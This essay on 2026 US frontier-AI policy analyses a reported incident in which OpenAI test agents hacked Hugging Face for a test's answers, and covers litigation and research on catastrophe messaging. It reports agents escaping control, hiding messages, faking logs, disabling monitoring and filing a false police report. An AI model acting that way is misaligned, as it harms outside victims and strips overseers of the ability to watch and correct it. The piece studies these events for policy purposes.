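*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Most did better at setting up institutions than at testing models or checking compliance.

California began to add the missing verification in September 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The state must publish its criteria for the organisations by 1 May 2027 and finish key work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

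Later that month, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside systems, Newsom asked for recommendations on stronger rules. Some were close to what he had vetoed in 2024, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) pointed out. State agencies and four outside experts wrote them in two months, and he released them on 18 November. They would:

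- set minimum safety standards for every large developer;
- require continuous checks by licensed auditors, who would give the state their findings unredacted;
- cut the deadline for most incident reports to 48 hours and include any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt;
- extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees;
- let the state cap the computing power that a company devotes to AI systems doing AI research;
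- let the state order the shutdown of a model in an emergency.

The auditors' independence needs particular care. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that tests models, told the state senate that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The report therefore suggests that officials might assign auditors to companies, and would let the state revoke the licence of an auditor who was not independent enough.

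The shutdown power is the most drastic proposal, but it has limits. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that an order would take effect immediately, after which the company could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order when the danger passed. Kapoor and Narayanan would probably still call this precautionary, but it does not bypass normal government, because a legislature has debated the power and a judge can review its use.

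None of this is law. The legislature returns on 7 December 2026, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly on incident reports and shutdowns. Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the plan, notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that Becerra did not mention the cap on AI research when he welcomed the report. Wiblin expects companies to challenge the plan in court as a violation of free speech or due process, or as an attempt to regulate beyond the state's borders. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. A bill passed by two thirds of each house can take effect when signed, but its sponsors might have to weaken it to win those votes.

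### The federal government in December 2026

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI. Its main federal policy is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that month, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. California's SB 53 also lets companies choose their safeguards, but once a large developer has published its framework, the state attorney general can sue if the developer doesn't follow it.

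Federal testing of models is voluntary as well. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, contrasts the FDA's $2.1 billion budget for drug oversight with the government's AI testing centre, which gets roughly $10 million annually. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business, so it could face the same conflict of interest as the old Atomic Energy Commission.

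Older institutions have done some AI oversight. Kornbluh reports that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, posed as attackers and got four leading chatbots to produce workable plans for a bombing and an attack on the power grid. Each took less than 12 hours. They needed no AI law to do this, but they could test only products that companies already offered to the public.

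The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would require incident reports and independent audits, and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Other bills would require a working off switch, make developers liable for hacking by their AI agents, or ban superintelligence until a federal agency exists to protect the public.

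Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a president's veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so a law that Trump opposes would need dozens of Republican votes.

Some want an expert agency like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Kornbluh supports the idea but sees a new difficulty in the Supreme Court letting the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. She would have Congress write specific duties and deadlines into the statute, with default rules that take effect if the agency misses a deadline. Congress did something similar for hazardous waste.

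### Ageing thresholds, divergent states and large firms

All three enacted laws use computing power as a proxy for danger, and the proxy gets worse with time. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls tenfold every two years, as in the estimates that Ho and colleagues cite, then by late 2027 a model needing only 10^25 operations will match one that needed 10^26 when Newsom signed SB 53, but the law would not cover the newer model.

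Supporters reply that a developer knows how much computing power it will use before training a model, but often learns what the model can do only afterwards. SB 53 also requires California's technology department to review the definitions every year from 2027, although only the legislature can change them. The European Commission can adjust its own threshold and designate a model that falls below it. The proposed federal ban on superintelligence instead defines AI by what it can do, such as accelerating AI research or continuing to run when someone tries to shut it down. But a developer can learn little from this definition until the model exists. A computing threshold seems reasonable for deciding who must report, where a mistake does little harm, but much weaker for deciding what is safe.

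Technology companies object more to the number of laws. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, wants one national rulebook and warned that states could adopt conflicting definitions and that small businesses would bear the heaviest costs. CCIA estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects, on its own assumptions, from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but very few of these concern frontier models.

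State requirements for frontier developers differ only modestly so far. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours would meet the ordinary deadlines in both California and New York, although California allows only 24 hours when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The differences would grow if California adopted its new recommendations and other states did not.

The federal government has tried to override state AI laws without a statute. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. Colorado replaced its AI act with a weaker one in May 2026, before any judge had ruled on the suits against the original, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The suits evidently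 contributed to that change.

An early draft of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The bill's Democratic author now proposes a federal minimum that states could exceed, but her Republican co-author has not agreed. The change would protect California's laws, but companies would still face different rules in different states.

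The complaint that regulation favours large firms is weak against SB 53, because the law's main duties start at $500 million in revenue and few small businesses can afford to train a model using 10^26 operations. The complaint is stronger against mandatory audits, because a new developer that crossed the threshold would have to pay for continuous checks, while its established rivals already have safety departments and know the auditors.

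Large companies can also gain influence because so few people understand the technology. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the working group whose report shaped SB 53, and he helped write the Carnegie study on implementing the law. He is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. An adviser to the study has moved to OpenAI, and one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services. The study discloses these moves, and none of them is improper. But California will have to recruit its inspectors from the same small group of experts, competing with companies that can pay far more.

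## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had given them. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and nobody was injured. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The Vietnamese newspaper Sài Gòn Giải Phóng reported that the agents accessed five customer datasets but left other models, applications and software packages alone.

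### From a report to the FBI to a state lawsuit

After the attack was reported to the FBI, Alabama's attorney general used the state's consumer protection law to subpoena OpenAI. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Senators also wrote letters asking for information, but Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported in September that congressional demands for key records had achieved little.

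A private lawsuit was also filed in September, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation. ABC Color's *California demanda a OpenAI por supuestos riesgos al público* (2026) dates his subpoena to that month, while IBTimes UK dates it to October. Both may be right, because the state's later complaint mentions more than one subpoena. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies.

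In November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, seeking court orders rather than money. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) treats the Hugging Face attack as one of many similar incidents. The others include an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police.

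California sued OpenAI on 16 November. California Attorney General Bonta argued in a statement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had found, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

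### Hacking law and intent

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. To convict someone under it of breaking into a computer, prosecutors generally have to prove that the person intended to enter without permission. OpenAI told its agents to attack test targets, and Hugging Face was not one of them. That instruction does not show that OpenAI intended the agents to break into Hugging Face, even if it supervised them badly.

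The agents were trying to get into Hugging Face, but the law does not treat software as a person who can have a guilty mind. If an employee commits a crime while doing his job, courts can attribute his intent to his employer. No settled rule lets them do the same with a program's goal. Prosecutors would therefore need evidence of what people at OpenAI knew or intended. If a manager saw agents on another company's system and let them continue, a jury might infer intent. Courts can also treat someone as having known the truth if he deliberately avoided learning it.

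Carelessness alone is not enough to break the hacking law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. A company that ignored the signs could be in serious trouble under that law, while one that missed them probably would not be.

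Hugging Face could sue under the same act, but it would have the same difficulty proving intent. A negligence claim wouldn't require intent, but California courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses. In 2019 the state's highest court rejected claims by businesses that had lost income, but suffered no injury or property damage, after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles.

An early test of the 1986 act also involved a program that did more than its author wanted. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He meant it to spread quietly, but it copied itself much faster than he expected and slowed or disabled thousands of machines, perhaps a tenth of the computers then on the internet.

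A jury convicted Morris in 1990. He appealed, arguing that he had not intended any damage, but the appeals court held that prosecutors only had to prove that he intended to enter the computers without permission. He received probation, community service and a fine of about $10,000.

The Morris ruling is less useful against OpenAI than it may look. Morris chose to send his program into other people's computers and misjudged what it would do there. OpenAI says its agents took actions "that no human directed" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). If that is true, the unauthorised access itself was unintended, and the ruling does not cover unintended access.

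The worm also led to a new institution. System administrators had struggled to share repairs during the outbreak, partly because many had disconnected from the network they used for email. Within weeks, the Defense Department's research agency funded the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University to collect reports of attacks and tell people how to fix their systems. CERT could not inspect or punish anyone, but it solved a communication problem that the criminal court dealing with Morris could not have solved. Congress also amended the old law in 1994 to cover some reckless damage and let victims sue.

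### Unfair competition and public nuisance

California's suit does not depend on criminal intent. The state's Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and the state has to prove only one of the three.

A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if no one lost money. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its tests while breaking its own internal policies. OpenAI could reply that its promises were too general to mislead anyone, or that people do not choose ChatGPT because of how the company runs its laboratory.

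A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law, so intent is again a problem if that law is a hacking statute. To decide whether a practice is unfair, judges often weigh its harm against its usefulness. This test suits an unsafe experiment better, but it leaves companies with little idea in advance of how much containment is enough.

The law's penalties may also be small. California wants $2,500 for each violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the OpenAI Group. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a judge counted 80 violations, the two defendants would together owe $400,000. The total could be far higher if the judge counted misleading messages instead. In 2022 a California appeals court approved $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic implants, because the company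 had sent so many deceptive communications.

Unlike the state, the advocacy groups must also show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct. California's highest court made this easier in 2023 by accepting that an organisation can count staff time spent responding to an unlawful practice as such a loss. But the groups still need to connect that time to what each of the five companies did.

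The second claim, public nuisance, is much older. California's nuisance statute dates from 1872 and covers harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. A classic example is a merchant who stores gunpowder among houses. The neighbours can ask a court to act before there is an explosion. This claim comes closest of all those against OpenAI to an ex ante rule, because a judge could order safer testing before anyone suffers serious harm.

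OpenAI can argue that the agents harmed one company and some of its customers, not the general public. California answers that unsafe tests endanger anyone who relies on a connected computer. OpenAI can also say that it has already fixed the problem. Bonta's evidence to the contrary includes an October report in which OpenAI said that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

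American courts disagree about how far public nuisance law extends. In California, paint companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing its dangers lost a case begun in 2000, and in 2019 they agreed to pay $305 million. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply nuisance law to opioid marketing, partly because it thought such policy belonged to legislators. Bonta's claim has an advantage over both because he objects to a dangerous activity, not the sale of a lawful product. If he wins, however, a judge without technical staff may have to decide how an AI laboratory should contain its agents.

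OpenAI's complaint that other laboratories have the same problem is probably a weak legal defence. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for losing barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios either, but the court said a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. The complaint is a stronger argument about policy, since an order against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic or Google.

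### Why SB 53 did not apply

On 10 August a California Assembly committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told the committee that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. His office later said that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

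The agents injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in property damage, so the attack did not fit any of the three kinds of incident that require actual harm. San Francisco Public Press summarized the rule as "no harm, no need to report".

The fourth kind, deception of the developer, is harder to judge. METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. SB 53 excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking ability, so one could reasonably argue that the exclusion did not apply. A prosecutor would still have to show that the deception revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk, a phrase no court has yet interpreted. The law is weakest on deception, where a warning would be most useful because a model that hides its actions may be dangerous long before it injures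 anyone.

Hugging Face could not have closed the gap by reporting the attack itself. Both companies and the public can use the state's reporting system, according to the California Governor's Office (2025), but the same definition of an incident applies to both. Hugging Face also could not sue for a violation, because SB 53 gives victims no right to do so, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

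On 22 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require companies to monitor frontier models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger protection against models that get around a company's internal controls (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

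Under SB 53, the time limit for reporting an incident starts when a company discovers it, so a company that doesn't watch its models closely may have nothing to report. With a duty to monitor, failing to watch them would itself be a violation. But OpenAI would carry out the monitoring it describes itself, so a regulator would still need some way to check it, such as the licensed auditors in Newsom's November recommendations.

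The press emphasized OpenAI's change of mind, though accounts of its earlier position differ. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company opposed SB 53. Diario TI, in *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, doubts that it did, because OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom complained about fragmented state rules without naming the bill. OpenAI's leaders did oppose the earlier SB 1047.

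### The victim and the senator

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thinks existing law on cyberattacks is largely sufficient. His view carries some weight because his company was the victim and might be expected to want new protection. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he also called the attack "very weird and unprecedented". The two positions are compatible, since breaking into a computer is illegal however unusual the intruder. But hacking law relies on proving what a person intended, and intent was the unusual part of this attack. Delangue's view is stronger for attacks that a person orders an agent to carry out.

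Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks settling for the narrower SB 53 over SB 1047 was a mistake. He told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right about reporting, because SB 1047 would have required a report when a model's unrequested behaviour clearly increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed whether the attack increased that risk, but the absence of an injury would not have exempted it from reporting.

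It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Its annual audits would have begun in 2026, so an outside auditor might have visited OpenAI once or not at all before July. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have put state policy about two years ahead, but nobody can test that estimate. Wiener wrote the bill and is running for Congress, so he has an interest in being proved right.

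Eight of California's members of Congress had urged Newsom to reject SB 1047, calling the risks it addressed hypothetical. The attack weakens that objection. Two of the eight, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said after the attack that they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna thinks the federal government should handle AI safety through a new institute, which Congress still has not created.

Wiener has since accepted that legislation may be too slow on its own. In early September he and two legislators from New York and Illinois asked AI companies to negotiate a safety pact that outsiders would verify. They wrote that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could currently act, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The Illinois legislator, Daniel Didech, had just gone further than SB 53 with his own state law, SB 315, the first in the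 country to make AI companies hire outside safety auditors.

### An OpenAI agent in an Australian health portal

In September 2026 Australians learned that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a portal of Medicare, their public health insurance system. California's complaint dates OpenAI's access to non-public data on Australian government websites to June, about three months before the public heard about it. The Australian inquiry into the case must establish what the agent saw and whether OpenAI told the government promptly.

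Australian privacy law already requires organisations, including government agencies, to notify people whose personal information has leaked if serious harm is likely. But the duty falls on whoever held the information, so it works well if an agency notices a break-in and badly if only the owner of the intruding agent knows about it. SB 53 does not help either, because it requires companies to report to a California office but not to warn a foreign victim.

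Much of the evidence is also in San Francisco. California can enforce a subpoena there, yet it alleges that OpenAI responded with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Australia would probably find it harder to compel OpenAI to produce records. It can pressure the company by restricting its business in Australia, but a smaller country with fewer customers could not apply much pressure this way. OpenAI says it has notified the affected organisations and published its findings.

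The problem extends beyond Australia. Mission Local mentions a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. Neither country's legislature can impose a reporting duty on everyone who might send an agent across its borders.

Governments solved a similar problem after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, when Sweden detected the radiation before the Soviet Union admitted the accident. By September they had adopted a convention that requires a country to warn others if a nuclear accident could send radiation across a border. A convention on AI agents would be harder to apply, because radiation drifts to neighbouring countries while an agent can reach a server anywhere. But a government could at least promise to pass on a company's report to the country concerned. This would need an agreement between governments, but not necessarily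 a new agency.

### Authority, knowledge, timing and incentive

Several American authorities had jurisdiction over the attack. The FBI could investigate a crime, the FTC and the states could investigate deception, and California could sue over a nuisance. Most of these powers are decades old and already applied to AI companies. But none of these authorities had the job of checking OpenAI's test environment beforehand. Congress or a state legislature could give that job to an existing body, as Illinois has done in part by requiring auditors.

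The worst failure was that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking another company, so even an honest and immediate report to the state would have come too late. After the attack, OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The public still learned a good deal about the agents from their report, but the researchers could not establish whether managers had ignored warnings, which is the question that matters most to a court.

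A subpoena can in principle go further than a voluntary investigation. Bonta's inquiry led OpenAI to admit to more than 80 losses of control, only 27 of which it had made public, according to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng. An old investigative power therefore produced information that SB 53's reporting rules had not. But the state says it still lacks details of most of these incidents, and it did not know what to ask for until there was a public scandal.

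The legal response began after the attack ended. California took four months to sue, which is fast for a complex case, and a judgment may take years. Because the damage was small, OpenAI and the authorities had time to learn from the attack. The same delay could have been disastrous in a more destructive attack. The quickest effective response came from Hugging Face's own security staff, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience. A less capable victim might not have noticed the agents.

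OpenAI changed its behaviour before any court ordered it to. Diario TI reports that by 18 August it had paused some of its work on frontier models, slowed some training and tightened its containment. The several investigations under way gave it legal reasons to do so, but it also had to protect its reputation and its own systems, which its agents had broken into too. It is unclear from the evidence which of these motives led to the changes.

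California has mixed incentives too. The state attracted $366 billion in AI venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but legislators must still decide whether to fund inspectors and let officials shut down a model, and they will know how much of their budget comes from the companies concerned.

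## Whether catastrophe scenarios weaken people's sense of agency

Critics say abstract risk scenarios weaken people's sense of agency, the belief that they can affect an outcome by acting alone or with others. These scenarios describe a possible catastrophe without a date, place, mechanism or role that the audience can connect to its own life. Many warnings about AI catastrophe fit this description. The attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, had a date, a victim and officials whom the public could ask to act.

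Critics of catastrophe scenarios often treat four separate claims as one. The scenarios may make catastrophe seem inevitable, make it seem remote, lead people to leave action to experts, or distract them from present harm. Each claim needs different evidence. Someone who thinks doom is certain and someone who thinks it is centuries away may both do nothing, but the same message would not persuade both to act.

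### Making catastrophe seem inevitable

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to the word "superhuman", whether it is used to predict triumph or doom. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Vallor thinks that anyone who accepts this as a measure of intelligence will start to see people as slow machines, and the arrival of better machines as "a foregone conclusion". She agrees that unreliable AI is dangerous in defence and critical infrastructure and urgently needs governing. In a passage quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The AI Mirror*, she argues that people "hold the power to resist" because they are the source of the danger.

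In *The problem with AI apocalypticism*, Norman Lewis argues that the experts who warn of extinction are fatalistic. He says that they assume technology alone determines how society develops, and that they treat people as passive objects.

But people who warn of catastrophe usually call for action to prevent it. An open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and a statement that May called for governments to treat preventing extinction from AI as a global priority. Neither request would make sense if catastrophe were certain. Lewis also complains that the same fatalism is driving a rush to regulate, but fatalism would normally discourage people from acting.

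The charge that catastrophe scenarios weaken people's sense of agency is fairer against people who expect catastrophe and also say that nobody can stop the technology. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) find this combination in influential work on existential risk, including Bostrom's. As a counterexample, they cite the United States' attempt to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 treaty banned the hostile use of such techniques, and research on them seems to have declined.

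### Making catastrophe seem remote

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI that escapes human control and found that almost none discussed the chips, investment, infrastructure or politics on which AI depends. They argue that this omission makes the scenarios less plausible. It also matters for agency, because a story in which AI simply improves by itself includes no factory, budget or vote where people could intervene.

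Psychologists would say such a story increases psychological distance, the feeling that an event is far away in time or space, happens to other people, or probably won't happen. According to a theory by Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, people think about distant events in general terms and about near ones in concrete detail. Someone can sincerely agree that extinction would be terrible and still not know what to do about it this week.

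However, how remote a catastrophe seems depends on how the writer presents it. Bareis and colleagues also found papers in which AI takes over suddenly, and they think these suggest that time to act is running out. Readers of those papers are more likely to feel hurried than indifferent. A writer can also make a scenario feel closer by setting it in a particular city and explaining what its council could have done.

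### Leaving action to experts

Cremer and Kemp ask who gets to define existential risk. In the most influential approach, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it permanently fails to reach an advanced technological future. A billion years of sustainable and equal life without much new technology would therefore count as a catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp think few people share this view, yet a small field that relies heavily on very rich donors uses it to advise governments. Bareis and colleagues add that exact probabilities make whoever calculates them seem authoritative.

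Cremer and Kemp also fear that leaders will use the threat of extinction to justify emergency powers. In a study they cite, more people died in natural disasters when governments used more of these powers, even after the researchers allowed for the severity of the disaster.

Some questions do need experts. A voter cannot test whether a model could help someone design a pathogen, and Cremer and Kemp accept that being unrepresentative does not make a view wrong. But experts have no special authority over which risks are worth taking. The Cambridge citizen board of 1976 separated the two issues by questioning scientists and then reaching its own conclusions.

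Cremer and Kemp report that citizens who deliberate about a danger often become more concerned and more prepared to act. This is evidence against the idea that frightening subjects make people passive. But members of a citizens' assembly have time, information and an official role, all of which someone reading an alarming headline usually lacks.

### Distracting from present harm

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, point out that governments pass only so many laws a year and researchers can study only so many problems. They accept some research on extinction, but think making it a global priority would take attention from surveillance, disinformation and the effect of AI on workers. They give a ban on openly released models as an example of a direct conflict between these concerns, since it might make a rogue AI less likely but could also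 make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reply in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that critics have not shown how talk of extinction causes people to neglect AI's present harms. Some critics say, for example, that such talk attracts investment to AI. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the money and the alarm. Even if the alarm attracted money, some of it could pay for work on present harms. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, but readers can check the reasoning for themselves.

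California is a small test case. In autumn 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, on catastrophic risk, and SB 243, on companion chatbots, two weeks apart. The legislature could evidently deal with both, although nobody knows what else it might have passed. The conflict over open models is harder to resolve because it would remain even with unlimited attention.

Distraction is also a different problem from a loss of agency. A campaigner who works on extinction risk instead of facial recognition may have the wrong priorities, but she still believes her actions matter.

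### Threat, self-efficacy and response efficacy

Psychologists distinguish self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry out an action, from response efficacy, the belief that the action would work. For example, a family warned about lead in its tap water needs to believe both that it can fit a filter and that the filter would remove the lead.

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte put these beliefs into her extended parallel process model. It describes how people respond to a frightening message:

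- They judge how serious the threat is and whether it could affect them. If it seems small, they ignore the message.
- If the threat seems large, they become afraid and consider whether they can do anything that would work.
- If they can, they try to control the danger, for example by fitting the filter.
- If they can't, they try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or dismissing the person who warned them.

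The model therefore predicts that a threat without a remedy will produce avoidance. This is a particular concern for AI because people cannot protect their own households from a catastrophe. The actions available to them are mostly collective, such as joining a campaign or writing to a legislator. Someone may be sure that she can write the letter (self-efficacy) but doubt that it will change anything (response efficacy), because companies lobby legislators and foreign developers can ignore the law. Telling her that catastrophe is inevitable would lower her response efficacy further, and telling her that only experts understand the subject would lower her self-efficacy.

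### Six decades of fear appeals

The largest body of evidence comes from research on fear appeals, messages that try to persuade people by describing the harm they will suffer if they ignore the advice. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants. It compared the attitudes, intentions and behaviour of people who received a more frightening message with those of people who received a milder one or none.

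The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations in the direction the message recommended. If the results are normally distributed, the average person in the frightened group was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group.

| Kind of message | Average effect (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 |
| With a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
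| Without one | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Recommending a single action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Recommending a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
| High fear compared with moderate fear | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 |

Frightening messages worked about twice as well when they offered a remedy, but they still worked a little without one. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which they backfired on average. This counts against the prediction that a threat without a remedy does harm, and supports the weaker prediction that it does less good than a threat with one. Making a moderately frightening message more frightening did not make it more effective, although only 21 samples tested this.

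Messages affected behaviour when they stressed the audience's own risk as well as the severity of the danger, but stressing severity alone had no clear effect. In one study of breast cancer, the more personal version included the line "You also run that risk!" This fits the idea that psychological distance discourages action.

Comparing studies of messages that offered a remedy with studies of messages that didn't is less reliable than it looks, because the studies also differed in other ways. Experiments that varied the remedy within a single study are better evidence, but their results conflict. In a 2009 study of smokers, a threat had no effect on intentions when paired with a weak efficacy message and a large effect (0.81) when paired with a strong one. In a 1987 study of exercise, a threat with no efficacy message had a slightly larger effect (1.42) than a threat with both kinds of efficacy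 message (1.22), though each comparison had only 40 people.

Another meta-analysis, from 2013, of just six studies found that a threat had an effect only when people's efficacy was high, according to the University of Waterloo's *Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns*. Both reviews suggest offering a remedy, but their findings differ on whether fear helps without one.

These results do not transfer easily to AI catastrophe. Most of the studies were about health or safety, where a person can get a vaccination or wear a seat belt without anyone else's agreement. They also measured whether people followed the advice, which is not the same as whether people felt they could affect an outcome.

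### A climate experiment in 63 countries

Climate change is closer to AI catastrophe because no one can prevent it alone. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Each participant did one intervention or, in the control group, read an unrelated literary passage. The study then measured their belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share information on social media. Participants could also do a tedious number-sorting task that paid for real trees.

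One group read facts about climate change in a "doom and gloom" style. This raised their willingness to share information by 12.1%, more than any other intervention, but they planted fewer trees than the control group. Several other interventions also reduced tree planting and none increased it, so fear may not be the cause. Any demanding exercise could have left people with less patience for the number-sorting task used to plant trees.

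Reducing psychological distance strengthened belief the most, by 2.3%. Participants in this group read about recent disasters in their own country and wrote about the effects on their community. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised support for policies the most, by 2.6%. Another group read about collective action that had succeeded, which should have raised response efficacy (the belief that acting will work), but this intervention was not the most effective on any measure.

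The effects were small and mostly limited to people who already accepted climate change. The experiment also measured them within a single session.

### Nuclear fear and the freeze movement

In the 1980s psychologists studied how the threat of nuclear war affected people. A task force of the American Psychiatric Association gave questionnaires to more than 1,000 schoolchildren around Boston, Los Angeles and Baltimore, and reported in 1982 that many were afraid and doubted that they had a future. The children were not a representative sample, and the researchers had no comparison group, so the study could establish that some children were afraid but not how common this fear was or how it affected them.

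Other researchers asked why some adults acted and most did not. Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw (1983) compared antinuclear activists with survivalists, who were preparing to live through a war. Both groups took the danger seriously, but the activists thought people could prevent a war, while the survivalists were more confident of surviving one. In a 1987 review, Susan Fiske found that the typical American supported a freeze on nuclear weapons, seldom worried about nuclear war and did nothing about it. Activists thought about the threat more and were more confident of their political influence. These findings fit Witte's model but don't prove it, because campaigning may itself have given activists that confidence.

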